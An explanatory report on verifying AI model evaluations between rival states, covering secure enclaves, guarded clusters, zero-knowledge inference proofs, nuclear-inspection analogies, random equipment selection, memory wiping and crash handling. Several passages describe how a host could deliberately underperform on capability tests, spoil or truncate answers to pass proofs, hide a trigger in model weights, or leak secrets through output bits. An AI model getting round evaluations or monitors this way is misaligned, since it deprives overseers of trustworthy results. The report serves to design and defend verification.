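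Enforcement may make a host less willing to accept the device. In one configuration, the AI chip stops working unless its owner installs new firmware about every three months. A host would worry that rivals with a say in those updates could switch off its AI in a crisis. Petrie and colleagues do not settle who would control the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states.

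They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. They also describe designing tests that withstand deliberate underperformance as a very difficult open problem, which better hardware alone would not solve. Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024.

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and a trusted computer then checks whether the sample fits the work the host declared. This check cannot measure how dangerous a model is, but it could help show that the machines serving customers are running the model that passed the test.

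Baker and colleagues say that tapping all the traffic between AI chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Fitting a tap to every chip in the world's data centres would also mean making and installing millions of devices. Taps conflict with the newest enclaves, which encrypt the links between GPUs, so the host would have to share the key or switch the encryption off.

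Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilots at two companies. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team has authority over the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo gives no results for either project, so although both show serious work, they don't yet show that the methods succeed.

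### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for shared equipment. The host would run the test on its own machines and send the inspector the proof as a file, which the inspector would check on its own computer. The inspector's software would never run on the machines that hold the weights, so it could not leak them through a power cable or a crash report.

The host first commits to its weights, *W*. The inspector then sends the tasks *x*₁ to *x*₂₀₀ and a random seed *r*. The host proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and for which

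*G*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + … + *G*(*x*₂₀₀, *y*₂₀₀) < 40, where each *y*ᵢ = *F*(*W*, *x*ᵢ, *r*)

Here *F* is the model's calculation, *y*ᵢ is its answer to task *i*, and *G* is the grading program, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Ideally, the inspector learns that the inequality is true and nothing about the weights, the answers or the exact score.

Proofs of this kind predate large chatbots. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) cites zkCNN, a 2021 system for proving a convolutional neural network's accuracy as well as its individual predictions. Convolutional networks are used mostly for images.

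The inspector can check such a proof without repeating the calculation. Suppose the host claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication would take about a trillion steps. The inspector can instead choose a column *r* of 10,000 random numbers and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 300 million steps. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. When the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number near 2 billion, a wrong table passes at most about once in 2 billion attempts.

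An inspector who did this directly would need to see the tables, and some of them contain the weights, so modern systems work on committed data instead. A related method called sumcheck reduces very many equations to a claim about the committed data at one random point, and the host opens the commitment only enough to prove that claim. The random choices come from a hash of the host's earlier messages, so the host can't pick convenient ones and the inspector doesn't need to be online.

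These methods need exact whole numbers, but models normally calculate with rounded decimals. Solberg therefore converts the model into an integer version in which every rounding step has only one correct result. The arithmetic also wraps around at a limit, so a host could exploit a sum that passed it to prove a false result. Sable includes checks that keep every sum below that limit.

### Speed and model size

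Proofs have become much faster since 2024, when zkLLM could prove each answer from a model of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Sable proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. With one proof per task, 95 inspections of 200 tasks each would produce that many.

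FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handled a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active for each token. On a single H100, it proved blocks of 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second. A computer has checked the mathematical proof of the protocol's security, but Anthropic has only tested the software that implements the protocol.

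The cost estimate for the invented model assumes that each task and its answer take up 4,096 tokens and that cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The model has one trillion parameters, about 31 times as many as the one Solberg tested.

- One task would take 92.5 seconds × 31.25, or about 48 minutes on one GPU, and would cost 6.4 cents × 31.25, or $2.
- All 200 tasks would take about 161 hours and cost $400. Sixteen GPUs could finish in about ten hours.

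FlashProve's figures give a shorter time. At 111 tokens per second, the 819,200 tokens in the 200 tasks would take about two hours. The invented model is 2.5 times as large, so it would take about five hours on one H100 if the same share of the model is active for each token.

That estimate assumes a lenient setting, which checks every token of an answer but accepts some that were not the model's first choice. By default, each FlashProve proof applies a stricter check to a single token, the one that follows the block. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, checking them all this way would require 200,000 proofs, which would take about 53 days on one GPU at the same rate.

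Each new version of the model needs a new commitment to its weights, which takes time to compute. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, the commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take 34 to 39 hours.

By these estimates, price no longer seems to be the main obstacle for short questions, but long tasks are much harder. If every task were a hacking exercise that used a million tokens, the work would cost nearly $100,000 at Sable's rate and take one GPU about four and a half years. The true figures would be higher because part of the calculation grows with the square of the length. Solberg's longest sequence, at 16,384 tokens, already filled 72 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory.

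### Where a valid proof could still mislead

The host has to read the tasks to run them, so a proof cannot keep them secret from the host. The inspector can withhold them until the host has committed to its weights, which prevents the host from retraining the model to fail those tasks. But each test then uses up 200 tasks, so a task generator that both sides have agreed on would suit this method better than a private collection.

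A host that wants a low score also has different motives from the cheats these systems aim to catch. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) targets companies that secretly serve customers a cheaper model. It checks random samples of the computation and works on the model as the company actually runs it, without needing an integer version. At the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Customers might accept that, but a host could spoil a correct solution by changing one token. Tightening the limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many samples and would still let the host spoil answers.

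FlashProve has a similar gap. Solberg notes that a truncated reply still passes as a shorter reply, so a host could cut off each answer just before the solution. FlashProve also does not check the random choices models normally make between likely tokens, so a host could run each task repeatedly and submit a failed attempt. Sable covers both the stopping point and the random choices, which makes it the better basis for an inspection even though it does not yet hide the weights.

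*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs much less computation. The host commits to a record of the calculation, then reveals a small random part of it, which takes a fraction of a millisecond each time. But the revealed part includes some of the model's weights. These weights and the data that authenticates them make up about half of a 3.4-megabyte proof, so two hundred proofs could give the inspector up to 340 megabytes of this material. The method would be safe for a secret model only if a machine inside a trusted cluster did the checking.

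Song objects more generally that, with an integer version, the host proves something about a model it does not normally use. Solberg would have the host use the integer version for its everyday service too. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the integer versions of two models scored up to 1.7 percentage points below the originals. That is three or four tasks out of 200, less than the spread of about six that chance alone produces near the limit. The difference could be larger on long tasks, where an early change affects everything that follows.

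The largest missing piece is a proof of the score. Sable and FlashProve prove claims about answers that the inspector can read. To release only a "pass" or "fail", developers would have to include the grading and counting of answers in the proof. This should add little to the proof if a few lines of code can grade the answers, but an AI grader would need a second large proof. Tasks with tools are harder because the proof would also have to cover the simulated computer the model attacks.

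### The options compared

Cryptographic proofs and a guarded cluster could complement each other. The host could prove its results on short generated questions every month, and the two sides could use the cluster once a year for sealed tasks and long exercises. For a first inspection between rivals, the cluster has the advantage of running the model and the tests with few changes, although its security still needs to be tested.

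| Option | Who or what must be trusted | Largest model handled | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine | 397 billion parameters in speed tests; Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size unpublished) in an evaluation | Two pilots between cooperating organisations | Cheap attacks by anyone with physical access |
| Trusted cluster | The inspector's machines and the host's guards | None yet; the invented model would fit on 16 H100s | Design only | The weights enter a rival's computer |
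| FlexHEG | The open design, its manufacture and the sealed case | None yet | Design only | No proven protection against tampering by a state |
| Network taps with recomputation | The taps and the computer that checks their data | No published result | Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s, still under way | Cannot measure a score or read encrypted traffic |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the inspector's checking software | 400.7 billion parameters (FlashProve) | Working software for short answers, but no hidden score from a large language model | The host sees the tasks, and long tasks are out of reach |

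## Convincing both states that the equipment can be trusted

Every way of running the test except mathematical proofs relies on a machine that one side could have rigged. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser of Princeton University described the inspector's fear that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

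The host also fears tampering by the inspector. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), an outside review of the British research programme, gives examples of tampering by each side. A host could add an override that forces a favourable answer. An inspector could hide extra sensors in the equipment, or a bypass around the part that holds back the secret data.

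### Who handles the equipment last

Neither side can rely on its own earlier examination of the machine once the other has been alone with it. The inspector would learn the most by taking the machine apart after the test, but by then it has held the host's secrets, so the host won't let the inspector take it away.

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, reduce the dispute to who gets the equipment last. A state that guards its secrets usually builds its own equipment and inspects it last, but two states can't both do that with one machine. The host requires total confidence that nothing will leak, while the inspector requires only "appropriate" confidence in the result, though either can veto the design.

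*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a scheme in which the host examines the equipment last, so the inspector never has private access to it just before a secret measurement. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to believe the result, and most of the methods in the paper are meant to provide one.

### Using one unit and dismantling others

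MacArthur and colleagues would replace the single machine with several identical ones. The two sides design the equipment together, and the host checks every copy. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. The copies taken home have never been exposed to secrets, so the host has no reason to keep them, and the inspector's laboratory can cut them open. The rest are sealed by both sides and stored as spares. The two sides test the chosen unit together before it measures anything secret.

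The host can't know which copies the inspector will take apart, as with the seals at the British site in 2010. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication.

The host might supply ten units, of which *k* are altered, and the inspector might dismantle three. The chance that at least one of those three is an altered unit is

1 − C(10 − *k*, 3) / C(10, 3)

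where C again counts the possible choices. With one altered unit, this is 1 − 84/120, or 30%. But a cheating host gains something only if the inspector also happens to pick an altered unit for the test itself.

| Altered units out of ten | Inspector finds at least one | Altered unit is in use and inspector finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 6% |
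| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

The host's best choice is to alter two units, and even then it is four times as likely to get caught as to succeed. That should deter a state that wants the treaty to survive, but one that plans to leave next year anyway might take the risk.

Dismantling more units makes an altered one easier to find but no less likely to be put into use. If the inspector took apart six units instead of three, the chance of finding a single altered unit would double to 60%. The chance of that unit being used would stay at 10%, because the inspector picks the working unit at random from ten. Only a larger pool would lower that chance, to 2% with 50 units.

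The table assumes that dismantling an altered unit always exposes the alteration. If the laboratory notices only half of all alterations, its chance of catching a single altered unit falls from 30% to 15%. The choice of units must also be random. NIST's *Beacon Project*, a page by the American standards agency, raises the question of who supplies the random numbers for sampling in general. Neither side should control them here. A host that could predict the choice would place its altered unit where it would escape dismantling, and an inspector who had secretly doctored one unit at the factory could pretend to pick it by chance. Throwing dice in front of both delegations would be an inexpensive solution.

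Keeping the copies identical is harder. MacArthur and colleagues call the selection "the tip of the iceberg" because somebody has to guard all the copies from the factory onward, and they admit that the process can be cumbersome and expensive. In the 2010 exercise, the two teams couldn't keep even one bag of seals in view.

The spares are especially vulnerable to tampering because they may sit in the host's building for months. Kouzes and Fuller would put seals on them and cameras in the room, so a cheat would have to defeat both at once. But Anderson and colleagues report that British weapons scientists thought a skilled counterfeiter could copy any commercial tag, so they turned to random patterns. Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, adds that the inspectors in the 2009 exercise relied on their seals only for short periods and would need new ideas for longer ones. Until such methods exist,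 it seems safer to make a new random draw, and dismantle another unit, before each inspection.

Random selection is affordable for an AI inspection but covers less. The guarded cluster's 16 GPUs cost $480,000, so the GPUs for ten such sets would cost $4.8 million, and dismantling three sets would destroy $1.44 million worth. Because the inspector supplies the machines in that arrangement, the host would dismantle the selected sets and look for hidden memory or transmitters. Kouzes and Fuller also suggest randomly selecting individual parts, such as the memory chips that hold the software, since these are cheap enough to replace before every use. In an AI server, storage drives and network adapters would be suitable parts to select.

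Random selection finds units that differ from the others, but it doesn't help against a back door that the manufacturer designed into every chip of that model. All ten sets would contain the back door, so the laboratory would have an example to examine, but it would have to recognise a few malicious circuits among billions of transistors.

### What Britain and Norway learned by building one together

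The British-Norwegian barrier was partly an experiment in how two parties can build and maintain joint confidence in equipment, according to Reistad in *Disarmament Verification*.

Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that joint design can help, provided it begins with a thorough specification of what data the equipment collects, how it analyses the data, and how engineers will build every part of the hardware and software. They also found that nobody can list the possible ways of tampering without considering the inspection procedures. For example, if the procedures let the host store the equipment between visits, the inspector has to guard against everything the host could do to it in that time.

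They wrote the barrier's software twice to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a high-level language that a compiler translates into the processor's instructions. The other was in assembly language, which corresponds closely to those instructions. Ada is easier to read, but the reader also has to trust the compiler. Assembly language leaves less translation to check, but the code is more tedious to read. The partners' 2015 paper does not say which version was easier to authenticate. Anderson and colleagues report that the British scientists preferred software simple enough for a mathematical proof of correctness, and mention Ada as a suitable language. Both sides would develop the software together and write it permanently into a chip.

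In December 2011, the partners invited experts from the United States and 12 countries without nuclear weapons to a three-day workshop in London. *The UK - Norway Initiative*, their report on the meeting, records widespread agreement that "major technological development is still required" before anyone could produce systems that both sides trust. The delegates accepted that an inspector with restricted access can never be completely confident, and discussed how much confidence would be enough without settling on an answer. They also warned that a real inspection might be more hostile than the exercises, in which both teams wanted to succeed.

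Four years later, the two governments still described authenticating equipment and then keeping track of it as "elaborate and time-consuming". They had also come to distinguish confidence from trust. A state may trust its rival very little and still be confident that it would detect cheating, and the equipment has to provide that confidence. This framing is more hopeful for AI inspections, since nobody expects Washington and Beijing to trust each other first.

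### Electronics simple enough to check

Kouzes and Fuller advised designers to choose an older processor if the newer one had features they didn't need, and to use a minimal operating system or none. Most teams did not take this advice very far. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, noted that one American barrier ran Windows XP and that their own first prototype ran Linux. They concluded that nobody had successfully demonstrated a viable system after thirty years of research. Their verdict is harsh, and they had an alternative to offer, but the designers of a rival system had said much the same at the 2011 workshop.

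Their second prototype is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two added circuit cards. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, mapped its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors, so Kütt and Glaser think it may be the best understood of all processors. They argue that a chip this weak leaves very little room for a hidden program, and that a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a back door to defeat an inspection device nobody had imagined.

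The program is only about 4,000 bytes long. It sorts the gamma rays into 12 broad energy ranges and compares the counts with a stored template. In the tests, the genuine item was a cobalt-60 source and the fake was the same source with a weak caesium-137 source added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times and could clearly tell them apart. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

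These were small laboratory sources, so the result shows that the old computer is fast enough but is only weak evidence about real warheads. The added cards also contain later commercial parts that an inspector would have to check, including a power supply module and the converter that digitises the detector's signal. Relying on the chip's age is an imperfect safeguard too, because a factory still makes the 6502 and could produce an altered one today. Kütt and Glaser plan to examine chips with X-ray microscopes and compare them with the known circuit, or to find a way to prove when a chip was made.

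No vintage computer can run a modern AI model. The Apple's processor runs at one million cycles per second. Even if it could do one multiplication in each cycle, which it can't, a model that needs a trillion multiplications per token would take more than 11 days to produce a single token.

The old processor could, however, control the output. The main computer would send it 200 marks, each a one or a zero, and the processor would count the ones, wait for the agreed time and switch on the green or red light. Both sides could read its few lines of code and examine every transistor. If the light is the only way for information to leave a well-guarded room, the host has good reason to believe that one run reveals at most one bit, however complicated or malicious the main computer is.

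The inspector gains much less from this. A counter that works perfectly will still show green if the main computer sends it 200 false zeros, so the inspector can't trust the light without trusting everything that produced the marks. Complexity is therefore a bigger obstacle to authentication than to certification, even though the host has much more to lose. This is also a reason to let the inspector supply the main computer, as in the guarded cluster.

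### Checking the software

Software has a major advantage over a radiation detector because it can be copied perfectly. No two detectors are exactly alike, so an inspector who dismantles one learns only indirectly about another. But if two copies of a program have the same hash, the inspector can study one at home for a year and know that the other is identical. Inspectors therefore don't need to choose software copies at random.

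The hash is useful only if someone has understood the program it was computed from. Kouzes and Fuller would have the inspector read all the source code, build it with the same compiler and tools, and confirm that the result matches the installed program. Reproducible builds make this comparison much easier. For widely sold commercial software, Kouzes and Fuller suggest buying another copy anonymously and comparing the two. This would expose a special version made for the inspection, but not a flaw that the supplier ships to every customer.

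Inspectors also must not rely on the machine to check its own files. A rigged storage drive could provide the approved file when someone checks the hash and a different file when the test starts. Before any weights enter the room, inspectors should remove some drives and read them with separate equipment. A drive that can detect which machine is reading it could still provide the approved file during this check, so the laboratory should also dismantle a few drives.

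The harness might be a few thousand lines long, and two teams could read it in a week. But it needs an AI library to do the model's arithmetic, a driver to pass commands to the GPUs, and an operating system. The GPUs, network adapters and drives also run built-in programs, called firmware, which manufacturers often keep secret. A fault in any of this software could change the score.

If all of this came to 30 million lines of code, one reviewer reading 1,000 lines a day, 250 days a year, would need 120 years. A team of 120 could finish in a year, but 1,000 lines a day is too fast to catch a clever saboteur, and the suppliers would have released new versions by then. Kouzes and Fuller say that if a component is not open to inspection, someone has to reverse-engineer it or find another way to show that it has no covert features. By their standards, an ordinary AI server would be almost unusable.

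The two sides can reduce the problem but not solve it. An inspection machine does not need printer drivers, a web browser or support for a hundred kinds of network card, so engineers could remove most of the operating system. They could also keep the same version of everything for several years. Independent laboratories could formally certify the security of the smaller parts, and Kouzes and Fuller describe a five-level scale, based on an international standard, for monitoring equipment. But the machine would still need the GPU's driver and firmware, which are both large.

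### Trials on models with known scores

Since nobody can read everything, the two sides also need to see the equipment work. Kouzes and Fuller would test a barrier on radioactive sources that contain no secrets, after the inspector has privately measured the same sources on separate equipment. Their barrier has an open mode, in which both sides can see all the data, and a secure mode, which shows only the indicator light.

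In an AI inspection, the known items would be the public models from the rehearsal, including the copy trained to exceed the limit. If the original solves about 10% of the 200 tasks and the trained copy about 40%, chance alone would give either model the wrong verdict less than once in 5,000 runs. A single wrong light would therefore almost certainly mean that something was broken or rigged.

In open mode, each side could compare the marks on all 200 tasks with those it had obtained at home. A few might differ because the chips round numbers differently, so the sides should agree beforehand on how many differences to accept. They should then repeat the trials in secure mode, since a rigged machine might work correctly only while people can see its data.

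The inspector should also shuffle the models. Suppose ten identical drives each contain either the weak or the strong version, chosen by coin toss. A host that secretly controlled the light but did not know which model was loaded would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly.

A few successful trials are weak evidence that equipment is reliable. The British-Norwegian barrier gave four correct results, but a device that was wrong half the time would do the same once in 16 attempts. If equipment gets 30 trials out of 30 right, the inspector can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials, all of them correct.

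Kouzes and Fuller stress that no number of trials can rule out a hidden switch, which stays dormant until a secret signal activates it. The signal could come from outside, for example by radio, so they want the casing to block signals going in as well as out. With an AI model, the host could hide the signal better by putting it in the weights of the secret model and leaving it out of the public ones. If the switch responded to one particular 64-bit pattern, a million trials with random patterns would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of setting it off. Finding such a switch requires reading the code and dismantling the hardware.

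Inspectors may want another trial straight after the secret test, to check that nobody altered the machine in between. They can run it in secure mode, which would release one more bit. Running it in open mode would be dangerous for the host, because the machine might still hold traces of the secret weights and could mix them into the data on the screen.

### Whether code can be built to forget

Despite these difficulties, a computer might be a better inspector than a person. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that people notice things around them and can recall them later, while engineers can design code not to remember or transmit anything beyond what the job requires. All parties can inspect the code "down to the byte" and prove that it is correct for its purpose, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

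Harack is right that a host can search an inspector's notepad but not their memory, and that small programs can be checked. A careful reader could check the Apple barrier's 4,000 bytes, or a counter that turns 200 marks into a light. A host could also cut the machine's power and keep it after the inspection, whereas it has to let a foreign official leave.

The argument becomes weaker as the program grows, because the guarantee that data is erased must also hold for every layer beneath the code. A harness may erase its own data while the driver writes an error log or a network adapter keeps a copy. A proof that the harness is correct would not cover the adapter. Harack's main example of a working system is the 2024 enclave pilot with GPT-2. He considers that technology good enough to start with for commercial models, but not for state secrets.

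A rigged computer could also store a copy of the whole model, which is far more than any person could remember. So a host that can't check the entire machine still has to keep it in the building.

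## Carrying out the inspection, from delivery to disposal

Because the machine stays with the host, someone still has to clear its memory and dispose of the hardware after the light comes on. The two sides also need to know beforehand what they will do if the equipment crashes.

Nobody has carried out an inspection like this. The illustrative sequence below draws on the warhead exercises and proposals for AI. It uses the invented case, in which a one-terabyte model passes if it solves fewer than 40 of 200 tasks. The inspector supplies the servers, and the test takes place on the host's territory.

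### One inspection from start to finish

| Step | Who acts | What the other side watches | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delivery | The inspector brings ten identical sealed sets of servers | The host checks the seals and compares the parts with the agreed list | Parts list and photographs of the seals |
| 2. Random choice | Both sides throw dice to pick one set to use and three for the host to dismantle | Each side watches the other's throws | The throws and the serial numbers |
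| 3. Trial | The inspector runs public models with known scores | The host sees all the data at first, then only the light | Expected and actual verdicts |
| 4. Isolation | The host searches everyone, removes outside cables and tests for connections | The inspector keeps the chosen set in view | List of the people and objects in the room |
| 5. Loading | The host loads the weights, and the inspector loads the sealed tasks | Each side watches the other's drive but can't read it | The hashes that the two sides exchanged earlier |
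| 6. Run | The machine works alone for an hour | The host monitors power and network traffic, and both sides guard the machine | The host's private power record and a joint log of events in the room |
| 7. Verdict | A separate clock releases the result | Both sides see the same light | One signed "pass", "fail" or "no result" |
| 8. Wiping | The host makes the machine overwrite its memory | The inspector watches the machine but not its replies | A signed note that the wipe succeeded |
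| 9. Disposal | The host destroys the storage and keeps the other parts | The inspector watches the destruction | Serial numbers of the destroyed parts |

Disassembling three sets could take weeks, so the sets have to arrive well before the run. Meanwhile, the chosen set and the six spares would stay under both sides' seals.

Both delegations would sign the record of each step before starting the next. In the 2009 warhead exercise, the teams also signed off their documentation together and held the measurement data jointly until the host released it, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010). The Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* describes how the host of the 2010 exercise kept the inspectors' notepads and gave them photocopies of the pages it had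 cleared. An AI host could handle inspectors' notes the same way. The signed verdict could leave the room as a short printed code, so that the inspectors carry no electronics out.

If either file doesn't match its hash at step 5, the equipment should wait until the usual time and report "no result". A separate warning light would be more helpful, but it would also be another output that a rigged machine could use to leak information.

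The two sides also have to define when a run begins. The safest choice is the moment the host connects the drive that holds the weights. Otherwise, the host could stop a test after a few minutes and call it a failed start.

### Showing that a memory is empty

Data left in the machine could expose both sides' secrets. The machine has held the host's weights and the inspector's 200 tasks, and after the inspectors leave, the host's laboratory can search it indefinitely.

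Deleting the files would not prevent this, because deletion usually removes only the computer's record of where a file is stored. The contents remain until something overwrites them. A program that overwrites the memory can also miss part of it while appearing to have filled it all, because the operating system decides where the program's data goes and may move some of it to a disk.

In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed a way to check that a machine's memory has been erased. A second device sends the machine enough random data to fill its memory, and the machine must then send all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns it correctly has no room left for anything else. If the machine had kept *b* bits of old data, it would have to guess *b* of the random bits, and its chance of success would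 be at most 1 in 2*ᵇ*, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

Sending everything back is slow, so in another version the machine returns only a short code calculated from the data. With an ordinary hash, the machine could calculate the code as the data arrived and store almost nothing. Perito and Tsudik therefore used a calculation that needs a key, and made the key the last part of the random data. The machine can't start calculating until the key arrives, so it has to store everything sent before it. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the code took another 28 with the fastest method.

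In an inspection, the short code also limits what can leak, because a machine allowed to answer a wipe with a terabyte of data could send back the weights. Since any reply is an output, the host should run the checking device and be the only one to read the replies.

The proof assumes that the checker knows exactly how much memory the machine has and that nobody has modified the hardware. A host can't take this for granted with a machine its rival built. A hidden chip could keep a copy of the weights even if all the memory on the parts list passed the test. Perito and Tsudik acknowledge that no check of this kind works against modified hardware. The three dismantled sets give the host some evidence that there is no hidden chip, but not enough to justify letting the machine leave.

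*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) notes that a machine can also trivially defeat these proofs if it can pass the work to another device, but shows that complete isolation is unnecessary as long as communication with that device is slow. The inspection machine has two servers with a fast link between them, so the host would have to wipe both at once. If it wiped them in turn, the data could move to the second server while the first was being wiped, and then back again.

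*Trials on AI hardware.* Amodo, the hardware firm with the recomputation pilot, is adapting this method to AI servers. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the firm's blog, describes experiments on Nvidia H200s. The machine generates the random data from a short seed instead of receiving it. It fills its memory with hashes, each calculated from earlier ones, and the checker asks for the values at random locations. The time limit is too short for the machine to recalculate a value it has deleted.

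The limit in these tests was one millisecond, enough time for the main processor to calculate about 40,900 hashes. Recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536, so a processor that was secretly 61% faster than declared could cheat at this setting. The margin would probably be wider in a real system, since samdorey considers one millisecond generous and the system could require faster replies.

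From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. With 15 terabytes of disks, wiping could take more than 24 hours. A test drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 when the team filled it completely. These estimates are provisional, and samdorey has corrected an earlier version that left out part of the security requirement.

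The invented cluster is small enough for the original method. A link of 400 gigabits per second could fill the 1.28 terabytes of memory on its 16 GPUs in about 26 seconds. Filling the servers' ordinary memory would take another minute or two.

However, some memory always stays unwiped, because the wiping program has to occupy some of it. Amodo hopes to reduce this to less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). A gibibyte is only about 0.1% of the invented model, but it could hold 67 million 128-bit encryption keys or all the inspector's tasks.

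**When to destroy instead.** *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) distinguishes this kind of erasure from permanent destruction. The protocols it tested, on three small microcontrollers, were meant to clear out malicious software. They are not designed to stop a laboratory that has the chips from recovering the old data, and a state that keeps the machine has a laboratory and plenty of time. Some do not clear everything, and one design in the paper's survey can prove the erasure of only a thirty-second of the memory.

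Destruction is therefore simpler for anything that keeps data without power. Ideally, the servers would have no disks and would load the weights straight into memory. The host could then wipe the memory, cut the power and grind up the few remaining storage chips, such as those that hold the firmware, while the inspectors watch. It would keep the GPUs, which are the expensive part.

The two sides could instead store the used set under joint seal for the next inspection, but the saving doesn't seem worth it, because the inspector could never dismantle that set to see whether the host had altered it. The unused spares are better to store because they have never held secret data.

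Wiping may be more useful before the run than after it. Perito and Tsudik's main aim was to erase a device and then install new software, knowing that nothing else was there. If the host wipes the machine just before step 5, it has some assurance that the memory contains only programs both sides have agreed on. The caveat about hidden chips also applies here.

### When the machine crashes

If the machine crashes 20 minutes into an hour-long run, engineers would normally read the logs, but here the logs may contain both sides' secrets. Even the time of the crash could reveal information, so the equipment should wait until the hour is up and then show "no result".

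*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a way to preserve evidence in which the inspected side keeps the full record of its computations and gives the other side only hashes. The other side can later use the hashes to check any part of the record it asks to have examined. Giving the other side the hash of a crash log would be risky, though, because a rigged harness could try about a billion versions of a log entry until the first 30 bits of the hash matched part of a key. If the two sides keep a log at all, both the log and its hash should stay in the room, encrypted and under joint seal.

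Most debugging can happen elsewhere. The host has the weights and has read the harness's code, so it can run the two together on its own machines with practice tasks, and it should have to do this before the visit. It could then report an unusual answer format in advance, and would have little excuse if that format later caused a run to fail. The inspector can meanwhile try to reproduce the crash on a spare set with a public model.

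If neither side can reproduce a mismatch or a crash, they face what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The failure looks the same whether the cause is cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. A host can expect to lose by cheating in secret if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the gain. But a host that can dismiss every crash as a malfunction never really gets caught, while an inspector who treats every crash as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of error or malice, but asks readers to suggest a procedure.

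### Limits on reruns

The obvious response to a crash is to try again, but each attempt gives a rigged machine another chance to send something out. If the rules allow up to two reruns, and only after "no result", the inspection can end in seven ways:

- "pass" or "fail" on the first, second or third run (six ways)
- "no result" on all three

This raises the limit from 1.58 bits to log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits. A rigged machine could then leak a 128-bit key in 46 inspections instead of 81. If each "no result" came with one of eight fault codes, there would be 658 possible endings, or about 9.4 bits, and 14 inspections would be enough. The host therefore has good reason to refuse fault codes, even though they would help the engineers.

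Reruns could also help a host cheat. If each rerun used new tasks, a host that could crash the machine whenever the model was heading for a "fail" could keep giving it another chance to pass by luck. Every rerun should therefore use the same weights, tasks and random seed. The results would then differ only by small rounding differences, and crashing the machine would only delay the inspection.

The counter that controls the light could also stop the host from avoiding a "fail" by crashing the main computer late in the test. If the counter receives each mark as soon as the harness scores the task, it can lock the verdict at "fail" when the model solves its fortieth task, and only a crash before that point could prevent the verdict.

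The second rerun should use a spare set of equipment, after another trial on a public model. If the spare works, the first set was probably faulty. If the spare also gives "no result", the cause is more likely to be something both runs had in common, such as the secret model or the sealed tasks. Chance is also a poor explanation, because if the equipment crashes once in every 50 rehearsals, three independent crashes in a row would happen only once in 125,000 inspections. But a shared software error could cause all three, so they would not prove that the host cheated.

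### After the third "no result"

At this point the two sides could fall back on managed access. A few escorted inspectors with numbered notepads would watch the model attempt some tasks on the host's machines. They would see some of the answers in full, so an honest host should want the equipment to work.

The fallback also gives the inspector a reason to supply equipment that fails. The host should therefore be allowed to dismantle the failed sets before the fallback applies, and the fallback should not apply if the host finds a fault that the inspector built in. The host could also limit how many answers the inspectors see.

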